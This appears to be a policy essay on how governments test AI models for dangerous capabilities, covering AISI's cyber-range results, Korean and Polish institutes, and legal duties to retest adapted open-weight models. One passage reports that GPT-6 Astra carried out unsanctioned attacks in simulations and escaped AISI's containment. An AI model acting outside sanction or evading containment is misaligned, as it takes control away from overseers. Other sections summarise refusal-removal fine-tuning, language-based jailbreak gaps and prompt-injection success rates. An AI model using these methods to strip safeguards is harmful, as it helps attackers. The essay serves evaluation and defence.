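AISI relies on voluntary agreements. It works with OpenAI and Anthropic, expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and added Microsoft in May 2026. A minister told Parliament in October 2025 that AISI had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). AISI tests models' skills in chemistry, biology and hacking.

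In return, companies get free testing by people skilled at finding flaws in their products. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

But AISI's access also depends on the US government. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official explained, "they're American companies". The companies did not confirm the report to Kelly before publication.

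AISI regained access after 17 days. Meanwhile, the British public could use models that British testers had been unable to examine in advance. AISI could have tested the public versions, but only with their safeguards on. Like the Fable 5 shutdown in June, the episode showed that a close ally's access to an American model can depend on a decision in Washington.

The British government could give AISI a legal right to test models before companies sell them in Britain. In October it announced plans that included changes to legislation (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Five weeks later, however, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described AISI as relying on the laboratories' goodwill. A legal right would also be difficult to use against a company whose own government had told it to refuse testing.

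AISI does not need anyone's permission to test open-weight models. In July 2026 it reported that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Such findings are directly useful to a ministry that plans to download a model, and any competent institute could run the same tests.

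### The tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI measures models' hacking skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range called The Last Ones, a small network with weak defences. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. Its defences followed many recommended practices, and AISI did not plant a way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

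AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help every time they completed a run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
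| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. The network had automatic protection, but no security team watched for the attack or responded to it. Some of the Windows defences were off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the network's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

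Other conditions could make the test harder than a real attack. Zero Energy was a small, tidy network, while a real ministry may have servers it has forgotten about and thousands of employees who can fall for a fraudulent email. AISI also thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than any prediction about a particular ministry. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably benefited from the same mistake in the settings and still failed every time, so something important changed between that model and the Astra models, regardless of the exact chance that either would get into the Treasury.

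AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, about a week before OpenAI launched the model, but did not publish the results until 1 December. An official who relied on the published report would therefore have had to wait until about two weeks after the launch. AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so a ministry choosing between Astra and Claude cannot yet use the range to compare them. AISI expects to test other companies' models.

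A foreign institute could afford the running costs, about $2,000 for twelve runs at the median price. Getting a version of Astra without safeguards, or spending five months building a suitable network to attack, would be much harder.

### Do these tests cover what British departments use?

Treasury staff use Microsoft's Copilot and an internal assistant called HMT-GPT, which runs on Claude and ChatGPT. In June 2026 a minister said these tools "have been assured to the appropriate security standards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Treasury* (2026). Parallel Parliament's *Home Office Artificial Intelligence* uses similar wording about the whole government. Each department approves its own tools and configures them so that its data stays secure and does not train public models. These conditions mainly concern security, and the Treasury's answer did not mention AISI or any test for dangerous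 capabilities.

AISI's results would still be useful to the Treasury if HMT-GPT used a version AISI had tested. Restoring a model's safeguards does not give it new hacking skills, so a test without them shows roughly the worst it could do if someone got around them. But ministers have not said which versions HMT-GPT uses, and in January 2026 the government declined to give a "running commentary" on which models AISI was testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether AISI has tested a version that HMT-GPT uses, though a Treasury official could perhaps ask a colleague.

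The department's own settings create a further gap. AISI found that, by the end of its work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, attackers needed sophisticated techniques to defeat the whole system. They would also set off many warnings while developing an attack, and would probably lose their account. Microsoft allows some customers with sensitive data to negotiate reduced monitoring. If a department has done this, the supplier's staff might not see the warnings, so AISI's findings are less reassuring for that department than for ordinary ChatGPT users.

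Departments also run their own trials. The team behind GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers citizens' questions about government services, recruited 10,136 people for its first pilot, and they asked 23,838 questions. The team later gave 641 people access through an app and found that users were happier with faster answers. Showing each answer as the model writes it would make the assistant feel faster, but the team says in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that it would first have to redesign some of its safety guardrails. A pilot like this is a good way to find confusing answers but a poor way to find out what a determined attacker could do, because people seeking help with government services have no reason to attack the assistant.

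The government recognises a version of this problem. Its account of using frontier models to look for flaws in government software, *When AI leaves the lab*, warns that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use.

Britain could close much of the gap by testing the exact combination that a department plans to use, including the model version, filters, monitoring and the databases the model can access. AISI probably could not do this for every department without neglecting its research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set the requirements for sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service certify private firms that can meet them. The department would then have a reason to withhold payment until a certified firm had finished testing.

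### South Korea's national models

South Korea builds its own models as well as buying foreign ones. Its science ministry chose five teams to develop national foundation models, general-purpose models that other organisations can adapt. The teams train them on Nvidia chips. As sponsor, the government has a say in how the models develop, and it would not need Washington's permission to test them.

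The ministry announced the results of the first round in January 2026. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that each team could earn up to 40 points for benchmark performance, 35 from expert reviewers and 25 for user experience. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, compared with an average of 79.7. SK Telecom and Upstage also advanced.

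The ministry eliminated the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI. According to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Naver Cloud failed the "sovereignty" requirements because of the weights in its model's encoder, a component that converts input into a form the rest of the model can use.

None of the three scores was specifically for safety. The benchmarks or the expert reviews may have included some safety questions, but the headline results do not show how the teams did on them, or whether anyone tested for dangerous capabilities. Naver lost its place over where a component came from, but it is not public whether a team would also have lost its place if its model gave useful advice on nerve agents.

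The risks considered in the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* include models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that could escape human oversight. The science ministry told mt.co.kr (*Can't verify safety before launch?*, 2026) that the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models by August 2026. It had not evaluated any of them before release, and Korea had no legal or institutional channel for receiving models early.

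In December 2025 the ministry published its first safety evaluation of a Korean model, Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that Kanana scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on various safety benchmarks. Those two models were more than a year old, so the comparison was not very demanding. A high score on a safety benchmark usually means that a model gives few harmful answers to a fixed set of questions, but it does not show what the model could do if someone removed its refusals.

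The ministry told mt.co.kr that few governments publish evaluations of commercial models. It said Britain had published only two, both jointly with the United States, and that several other countries had published none. The ministry is right that publication is unusual, but its count for Britain is too low, because AISI had by then also published results for Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

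### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, could make up for some of this. It places extra duties on developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life, and have a system for responding to safety incidents.

This threshold is high for a national project. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a model is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. The NC AI team planned a model with about 100 billion parameters, according to ETRI, a government-funded research institute that belonged to the team. If the team had trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the total would have been:

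6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

That is about an eighth of the threshold. The team would have needed more than 160 trillion tokens to reach it. Many modern models use only some of their parameters for each token, which lowers the total further. So a Korean ministry could run its services on a national model that is not subject to the Act's strictest safety duties, although the Act's rules on generative AI and high-risk uses might still apply.

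A threshold based on computation makes some sense, because the most capable models have generally needed the most computation. But open models now trail the best closed ones by a few months, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. The duties also fall on the developer, and they do not require it to give the Korea AI Safety Institute a copy of the model before release.

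The ministry runs the competition, so it could more simply require every team to submit its model to the institute before the next round, and eliminate any team whose model exceeded a published danger threshold without adequate safeguards. It has already shown with Naver that it is willing to eliminate teams.

Korea's institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI, a foreign developer, in June 2026. VOI's *South Korea Partners with OpenAI, Joins Global AI Security Club* describes it as the fourth of its kind, after those with the United States, Britain and Japan. The two sides will exchange technical information and develop safety evaluations suited to the Korean language and society. By August, the agreement had not led to a pre-release test.

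### Japan, Singapore, India and Poland

Japan, Singapore and India each have an AI safety institute and support domestic models. Japan's institute reached its agreement with OpenAI before Korea's did. According to the Korean ministry, neither Japan nor Singapore had published an evaluation of a commercial model by August 2026. The ministry was comparing itself with its rivals, so its claim deserves some caution.

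India set up its institute in 2025 as a network of universities and research bodies. It is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that also subsidises computing power for Sarvam and other developers of Indian models. The mission could ask for a dangerous-capability test in exchange for this subsidy, but whether it has done so is not public.

Poland's institute is part of NASK, a state-owned research organisation in Warsaw that also runs the national cyberattack response team. NASK created its AI security centre in December 2024. On 23 October 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement with NASK "to explore collaboration" on safety, security and technical research. *OpenAI signs AI safety research deal with Poland's NASK institute* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two will work on evaluating advanced models, finding their weaknesses and improving safeguards.

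The agreement is not yet a testing programme. OpenAI had not disclosed a budget, timetable, first projects or testing methods, according to EconoTimes' *Poland's NASK and OpenAI Sign Pact to Explore AI Safety Research* (2026). NASK's cyber team already had access to OpenAI's security models and used them to help find six now-fixed flaws in MikroTik routers. But that access was for using the models, not for testing whether they are safe to supply to Polish ministries. For that, NASK would need the kind of access AISI had in 2025, which OpenAI has not publicly promised.

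### The missing testers in the Gulf

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are among the most ambitious buyers of AI, but neither is publicly known to have an institute that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Neither was a founding member of the international network of safety institutes in November 2024. Saudi Arabia's powerful Data and AI Authority writes guidance on AI ethics and also developed ALLaM, the Arabic model that Humain now offers.

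Both states could afford good computers and staff, but getting access to models without safeguards would be harder, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have to trust the institute with something more dangerous than the product. In the UAE, such an institute could examine OpenAI's promised risk evaluation before the company puts a new model's weights in Abu Dhabi. Without one, the Emirati government has to take OpenAI's word for the result or hire an outside evaluator.

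### Joint tests and the language problem

Small institutes can share the work. The international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, runs joint exercises in which members test the same models and compare methods. In July 2025 it reported on tests of AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common practices.

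In an earlier exercise led by Singapore's institute, participants translated thousands of harmful requests and tried them on two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Korean, Telugu and Kiswahili. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the type of harm. Automated graders were sometimes unreliable, so speakers of each language had to check the results.

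This is a strong reason for a buying country to do some tests itself. A developer in San Francisco may have tested a refusal thousands of times in English, but the health ministry's analyst would ask about virus mutations in Malay, and so would an attacker who had noticed that the model refused less often in Malay. A local institute can find such a weakness with native speakers, some expert advice and an account that the supplier has agreed not to ban, without a large computing budget or secret access.

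The joint exercises are designed to improve testing methods, so a ministry should not treat them as approval of a product. Members could make them more useful to buyers by agreeing to accept each other's dangerous-capability results. AISI's findings on a model's hacking skills apply in Nairobi as much as in London if the model version is the same. The Kenyan government could then concentrate on testing the model in Kiswahili and testing its own filters.

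### Can a promoter of national AI judge it?

Many of these institutes belong to organisations that want AI to succeed. AISI is a directorate of Britain's science and technology department, whose minister signed the memorandum with OpenAI. The government announced a similar memorandum with Anthropic when it gave AISI its current name, according to IT Pro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*. A critic could reasonably ask whether the department would publish a result that embarrassed one of its partners.

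The conflict is greater when the state also builds the model. South Korea's institute is part of ETRI, which competed in the national model project as a member of the NC AI team. NASK helped to create PLLuM, a Polish language model. NAWA's *Innovation in Polish science* announces that another state agency will adopt PLLuM, and quotes the director of NASK's AI security centre calling this a signal that the model "is truly needed". He may well be right, but he was helping to promote a model whose faults his centre might have to find.

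Some of these bodies do publish unwelcome findings, which is the best reply to doubts about their independence. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. It also disclosed that it had failed to contain the agents it was testing. In South Korea, the ministry eliminated ETRI's team from the competition, even though ETRI is a government institute. A fully separate regulator might look more independent but know less, because much of AISI's knowledge comes from working closely with developers.

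This is a good defence of the staff's honesty, but it does not address the choice of what to test and publish. The director of Korea's institute said in January 2025 that the institute would not disclose its evaluation results, according to asiae.co.kr's *AI Safety Research Director*. The institute later published a comparison in which a Korean model beat two foreign ones. That result may be accurate, but readers cannot tell whether the institute withheld less flattering ones.

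Governments could fix this without creating new agencies. Before it starts testing, each institute could announce which models it will test, and it could then publish at least a short result for each one. If its own government has paid for a model, the institute could ask another member of the network to repeat the most important tests. AISI already shares its testing software, Inspect, for free, and several other national institutes use it. If NASK gave AISI the weights of PLLuM and agreed to publish whatever AISI found, Polish ministries would have a better reason to trust the model than the word of NASK, which helped build it.

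## Dangerous-capability testing of models that governments adapt

A test result applies to the version of a model that the testers used. A government that downloads an open-weight model often changes it, perhaps by training it on official documents, teaching it another language or connecting it to a database. The developer's results may then no longer hold. To allow for this, before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it trained one of them to be as dangerous as possible and tested the result. Nvidia promotes Nemotron as a model for others to adapt, but the safety tests it names mostly check the model as released. The law seldom requires a government to test the model again after changing it.

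### Small changes with large effects

Nvidia's work on Nemotron 3.5 Super indicates how much a little extra training can do. The model has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. According to the technical report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia trained it on a further 100 billion tokens, about a tenth of them in Indian languages. Its score on a mathematics test in those languages rose from 72.7 to 82.5 per cent. By the formula used earlier for South Korea's national models, the extra training took 6 × 12 billion × 100 billion, or about 7 × 10^21 operations, which is very little by industry standards.

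Nvidia then trained the model on 65 billion tokens of software-engineering material. In one set-up, the share of real software faults it could fix rose from 48.4 to 61.8 per cent. But the same training damaged its ability to use very long documents, lowering its score on a test of that ability to 33.5. Another round of training was needed to raise the score to 81. Nvidia noticed the damage because it tested for it, but a ministry that taught a model Hindi and then tested only its Hindi could miss a similar decline in how reliably the model refuses harmful requests.

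The order of training also matters. Nvidia added the Indian languages first and did the safety training afterwards. A ministry that adapts the finished model adds its own training after the safety training, which may weaken the model's refusals. It could instead start from the base version, which Nvidia also publishes, but that version has had no safety training.

Adaptation can also make a model better than its developer's tests would suggest. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026) reports that three public research institutes, Argonne in the United States, Jülich in Germany and RIKEN in Japan, are building AI agents on Nemotron 3.5 Super. Lila Sciences, a private company, trained the model further to design recipes for quantum dots, tiny crystals used in electronics. Its version was 61 per cent accurate and beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Quantum dots are harmless, but a national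 laboratory could use the same approach to make a model unusually good at virology, and general tests of the original model would not show how good the adapted version had become.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker would not use the released version of an open model. Developers had often estimated the risk of misuse by measuring how often that version refused unsafe requests. The paper's team at OpenAI instead took the attacker's role, using gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They assumed the attacker had skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. Many governments that buy sovereign AI have similar resources and the same limitation.

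The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little or no loss of general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as they could in two areas.

The researchers trained the model for biology by having it search the web while it worked and giving it specialist data, including laboratory procedures with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They compared the results in both areas with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below the "High" risk level in its Preparedness Framework. The biology comparison also included open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi K2) and Alibaba (Qwen 3).

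| Area | Effect of the extra training | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Large gains on many tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
| Hacking | Slight gains, within the margin of error | Worse on every test | Not compared |

One biology test shows why refusal rates are a poor guide to a model's capabilities. The test consists of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the training it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20 per cent. The knowledge was already in the weights or available through a web search. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, which is closer to the practical work of making a pathogen.

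The hacking results were much less worrying. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and web searches rarely helped it. Without hints, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could complete an attack on a simulated network.

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers saw a draft, details of the training data and earlier results, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. They made 22 recommendations, of which OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked most urgent. One result was a new test based on procedures that experts had used themselves and that were not available online. SecureBio also ran its own tests and found that the retrained model generally did better than DeepSeek's but was less reliable than o3. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory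 Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" risk in biology, chemistry or hacking.

This test is much stronger evidence for a buyer than a refusal rate. If OpenAI's best training methods could not make the model highly dangerous in August 2025, a health ministry training it to read laboratory reports is unlikely to have done so by accident. OpenAI's comparison with other open models was also cautious, because it did not retrain those models, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become.

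Some limits of the result matter more for governments than for ordinary users. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their specialist data was fairly small and their supporting software simple. A state laboratory may have decades of unpublished research that it could give the model access to. Much of the improvement in biology came from web browsing and the removal of refusals, so the tools a ministry connects to a model may matter as much as the training.

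The capability ceiling that OpenAI measured for gpt-oss can also rise over time, because methods for improving the same weights have gotten better. Nvidia improved both Nemotron 3.5 models partly by training them to imitate larger models. A government could now train gpt-oss the same way, using open models far stronger than any that existed in August 2025.

Another objection is to OpenAI's argument that the release added little to what other open models could already do. Every developer could say this about a model slightly better than the last one, even as the small increases added up to serious danger. Wallace and colleagues accept this point and recommend also considering absolute risk. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss, but a government that asks only whether its national model is more dangerous than models people can already download would almost always be reassured.

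### What Nvidia tests before releasing Nemotron

Nvidia has published a good deal about how it trains Nemotron to respond to unsafe requests. For Nemotron 3 Super, it sorted these requests into classes and wrote a response policy for each, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). It then filtered out training examples with unsafe answers. For the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, it kept about 45,000 English examples and added about 15,000 in each of six other languages: German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese (*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026)).

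That makes about 135,000 safety examples, none of them in Arabic, Korean or Telugu. Refusals learned in one language often carry over to others, though the joint exercise led by Singapore's institute found that safeguards worked less well in some languages. A government that improves Ultra's Arabic would make the model more useful to everyone who writes in Arabic, including attackers, and would have to check for itself whether the model still reliably refuses harmful requests in Arabic.

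The tests Nvidia names mainly measure behaviour. In one model card, the document that accompanies a released model, Nvidia lists four public tools and datasets, along with its own tests for child safety and dehumanising content. One of the four is Garak, a program that tries many known ways to trick a model. These tests can show whether a model produces harmful content or whether a known trick defeats its safeguards, but none of them is a dangerous-capability test like OpenAI's. A ministry choosing Nemotron should ask Nvidia whether it has done such a test on the exact version the ministry plans to use.

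Amazon hired an outside company to test its closed model Nova 2.0 Lite in a study with nearly 800 participants (*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026)). The study found that the model was below Amazon's overall danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the model did help people plan radiological attacks, so Amazon improved its filters and monitoring for that subject. Amazon could do this because it hosts the model, whereas Nvidia could not add a filter to a copy of Nemotron that a ministry had downloaded.

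In *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), outside researchers attacked Nemotron 3 Ultra as it worked as an agent on simulated tasks involving computer files, finance and telecoms. With no defences around the model, 70.5 per cent of direct attacks succeeded, which made it one of the most vulnerable models in the study. Indirect attacks, which typically hide a harmful instruction in material that the agent reads, succeeded 48.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then used an automated search to design protective software for each type of task. With this software, only 2.9 per cent of direct attacks and 8.6 per cent of indirect attacks succeeded, and the agent did its legitimate work slightly better.

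This is encouraging because a careful government could add such protection without retraining the model. But the researchers designed the software for a particular model and type of task, so it may not work as well if a ministry fine-tunes the model or gives its agents new work.

On another model's page, Nvidia does tell anyone who builds a foundation model or a fine-tuned version into a larger system to do further testing with data from the intended use. This is sound advice, but it leaves the work to the buyer. The page for one version of the smaller Nemotron 3.5 model, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026), recommends that version for further training and adaptation to specialist fields, so Nvidia expects many customers to need to do this testing.

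### The frameworks of Nvidia, G42 and Naver

All three companies signed the Seoul commitments and published a safety framework. They approach the problem very differently.

| | Nvidia (August 2025) | G42 (February 2025) | Naver (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers stronger measures | A score from 1 to 5 for use, capabilities and autonomy | Capability thresholds | The expected impact of a service |
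| Biological and cyber risks | Listed as hazards of frontier models | Among the areas it assesses | No separate category |
| Scope | Nvidia's own products | G42's AI systems, including products it deploys externally | AI that Naver develops and uses |
| Promised publications | Model cards | Transparency report | Progress report |

Nvidia rates each product by the highest of its three scores. A model that translates text would score low, while one for defence would score at least 4 and need approval from the head of a business unit. A score of 5 requires approval from an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee. For a detailed assessment, Nvidia scores the likelihood, severity and observability of each hazard up to 4 points each, then multiplies them, for a maximum of 64. In an example about disinformation, controls such as blocking toxic prompts and limiting request rates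 cut the score from 49 to 5.

A ministry that runs the model can leave out those controls, which would put the risk back near 49. It can also change the three factors behind the first score, for instance by letting a model that Nvidia assessed for hospitals act for the army without human approval. Nvidia would reassess its own product after such a change, but its framework does not require a customer to do so.

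Simkin and colleagues define a frontier model as one that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and state that Nvidia was not developing any. This definition is narrower than the one in the Seoul commitments, which also covers models that match the most advanced. The difference could soon matter, because Nvidia promises "frontier-class accuracy" for its Nemotron 4 family, due in early 2027 (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Unveils Nemotron 4, Its Next Open AI Models*). A model that equalled the best closed models would fall outside Nvidia's definition, although it could get a 5 under Nvidia's scoring system for other reasons.

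For frontier models, Nvidia plans to limit unrestricted fine-tuning in NeMo Customizer, its tool for adapting models, to make it harder to train a model to perform dangerous tasks or refuse fewer requests. Of the measures in the three frameworks, this one bears most directly on adapted models. It would work for customers who use Nvidia's tool, but anyone with the weights can use other training software.

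G42's approach is closer to OpenAI's. G42 defines capability thresholds at which a system needs stronger safeguards. Its risk analysis covers biological risks, cyber security and autonomous operations, with advice from outside experts, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025). G42 also promised annual external reviews and a transparency report. These promises matter because G42 is both a supplier and a buyer. If it adapts somebody else's open model and sells the result to an Emirati ministry, it seems sensible to treat the adapted model as G42's product, which needs G42's tests. It is less clear what happens if the ministry then trains the model further.

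Naver has moved in the other direction. In its first framework, from 2024, it aimed to evaluate its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. It also planned to restrict specialised systems, such as those for developing biochemical materials, to qualified users, and to hold back any system that needed more safeguards (Naver). NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) replaced these rules with a review of each service, based on how severely it could affect people's lives, their economic interests or their protection from discrimination, and whether it is for a sensitive field or a broad public.

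There is a good argument for Naver's change. The company increasingly combines several models, its own and others', in one service, and a model that is harmless in a shopping assistant may be dangerous in a hospital. The same reasoning applies to governments, since adapting a model mostly means giving it a new context. For high-impact services in sensitive fields, Naver also requires an assessment before launch and continued evaluation afterwards. But the new framework sets no capability level at which Naver must stop. The shopping assistant's model might contain detailed knowledge about pathogens, and people reviewing the shopping service would have little reason to check. Naver also wants to sell sovereign AI abroad, where the customer, not Naver, will often decide what the service is.

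### Who must test again by law

The European Union has the most specific rule on modified models. Its AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning the company or body that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the provider must then evaluate the model and reduce those risks. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider. The main test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes that it does if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

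For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is therefore about 3.3 × 10^24. The table shows how far some modifications fall below it. The first row assumes that a model with 12 billion active parameters is trained three times on 500 examples of 1,000 tokens each.

| Modification | Operations | Share of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model not to refuse, with 500 examples | 1.1 × 10^17 | 0.000003% |
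| Nvidia's training of Nemotron 3.5 Super in Indian languages | 7.2 × 10^21 | 0.2% |
| A fairly large fine-tune | 10^22 | 0.3% |
| The line for a 10^25 model | 3.3 × 10^24 | 100% |

The threshold is lower for smaller models, but most governments would still stay well below it. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for 2.1 million H100 hours, so a modifier would cross the threshold after roughly 700,000 hours on the same chips. That would cost $1.4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. An attacker with the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed might just cross it. The health ministry that removes a refusal with a few hundred examples would stay far below it.

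Applying the rule requires knowing how much computation the original model's training used. If a modifier does not know this and cannot estimate it, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the threshold is fixed at a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. Nvidia has published enough about Nemotron 3 Ultra (55 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens) to allow an estimate of 6.6 × 10^24 operations, which puts the threshold at about 2.2 × 10^24. If Nvidia had published nothing, the threshold for a ministry would be 3.3 × 10^22, about the amount needed to give Ultra the same 100-billion-token training in Indian languages. Developers who disclose more about training therefore spare their customers some legal duties.

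That estimate also puts Ultra below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, although the true figure is higher because the estimate leaves out later training. If the true figure is also below the threshold, the Act does not require Nvidia to evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities unless the Commission designates it. Without that designation, the ministry would be adapting a model that nobody had a legal duty to test for such capabilities.

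The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold for treating those who modify a model as its providers. Its *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and that most fine-tuning will not trigger these obligations. Without such a threshold, a town council that trained a model on its parking regulations might have to document it like a major developer. The threshold is also based on computation, which is easy to measure and hard to dispute.

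But computation is a poor measure of danger, because the change in the table that needs the least of it removes the safeguards. Lila's work on quantum dots also suggests that specialist training can take an open model past the best closed ones at a particular task. A better rule would keep the Commission's threshold but also require testing, however little computation is used, whenever a government deliberately reduces a model's refusals or trains it on specialist data in virology, chemistry or hacking. It would still exempt a model trained on parking regulations.

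This limited duty mostly disappears outside the EU. The original developer keeps its obligations for a model that others build into products in the EU, unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A ministry in Abu Dhabi can benefit from any tests OpenAI or Nvidia publishes to meet those obligations. But if the ministry changes the model for use at home, it has no duties to the Commission, because it has put nothing on the EU market. An Emirati company that sold the changed model to a German hospital could have duties. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army would be in much the same position as the ministry.

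California's frontier AI law of 2025 is even less likely to cover an adapted model. As enacted, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those the same developer uses for later modifications. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and report on new models. OpenAI has to comply because of its biggest models, but gpt-oss falls far below the threshold, and California has no realistic way to make a foreign ministry comply. South Korea's AI Basic Act uses the same 10^26 figure.

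### A test that a ministry could afford

A government can require its own retest of an adapted model in the order that approves the model for use. The cheapest part of the retest is comparing refusals before and after the adaptation. A health ministry could ask both versions the same 300 unsafe questions in every language its staff use, and native speakers should check the answers. If the original answered 15 and the adapted version answered 45, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the ministry could restore the refusals or add a filter before anyone used the model.

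Testing for dangerous capabilities is more expensive, and not every adaptation needs it. A tax authority that trains gpt-oss on its own letters can reasonably rely on OpenAI's 2025 study, because training on those letters would not teach the model virology. The authority should still check that the model refuses harmful requests. A national laboratory that trains a model on unpublished pathogen research cannot rely on the study, and neither can a cyber-defence agency that gives a model hacking tools. Both should have an outside team, working in a secure facility, remove the refusals from a copy of the model and test what it can do. The national AI safety institute could do this if it has the staff, or it could ask a better-equipped partner such as Britain's institute.

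Some agencies will object to outside testing because their training data is secret. The testers would need the adapted weights but not necessarily the data, and they could work in the agency's own building. An agency that refuses outside testing should at least have to tell the responsible minister in writing that the developer's test results no longer apply.
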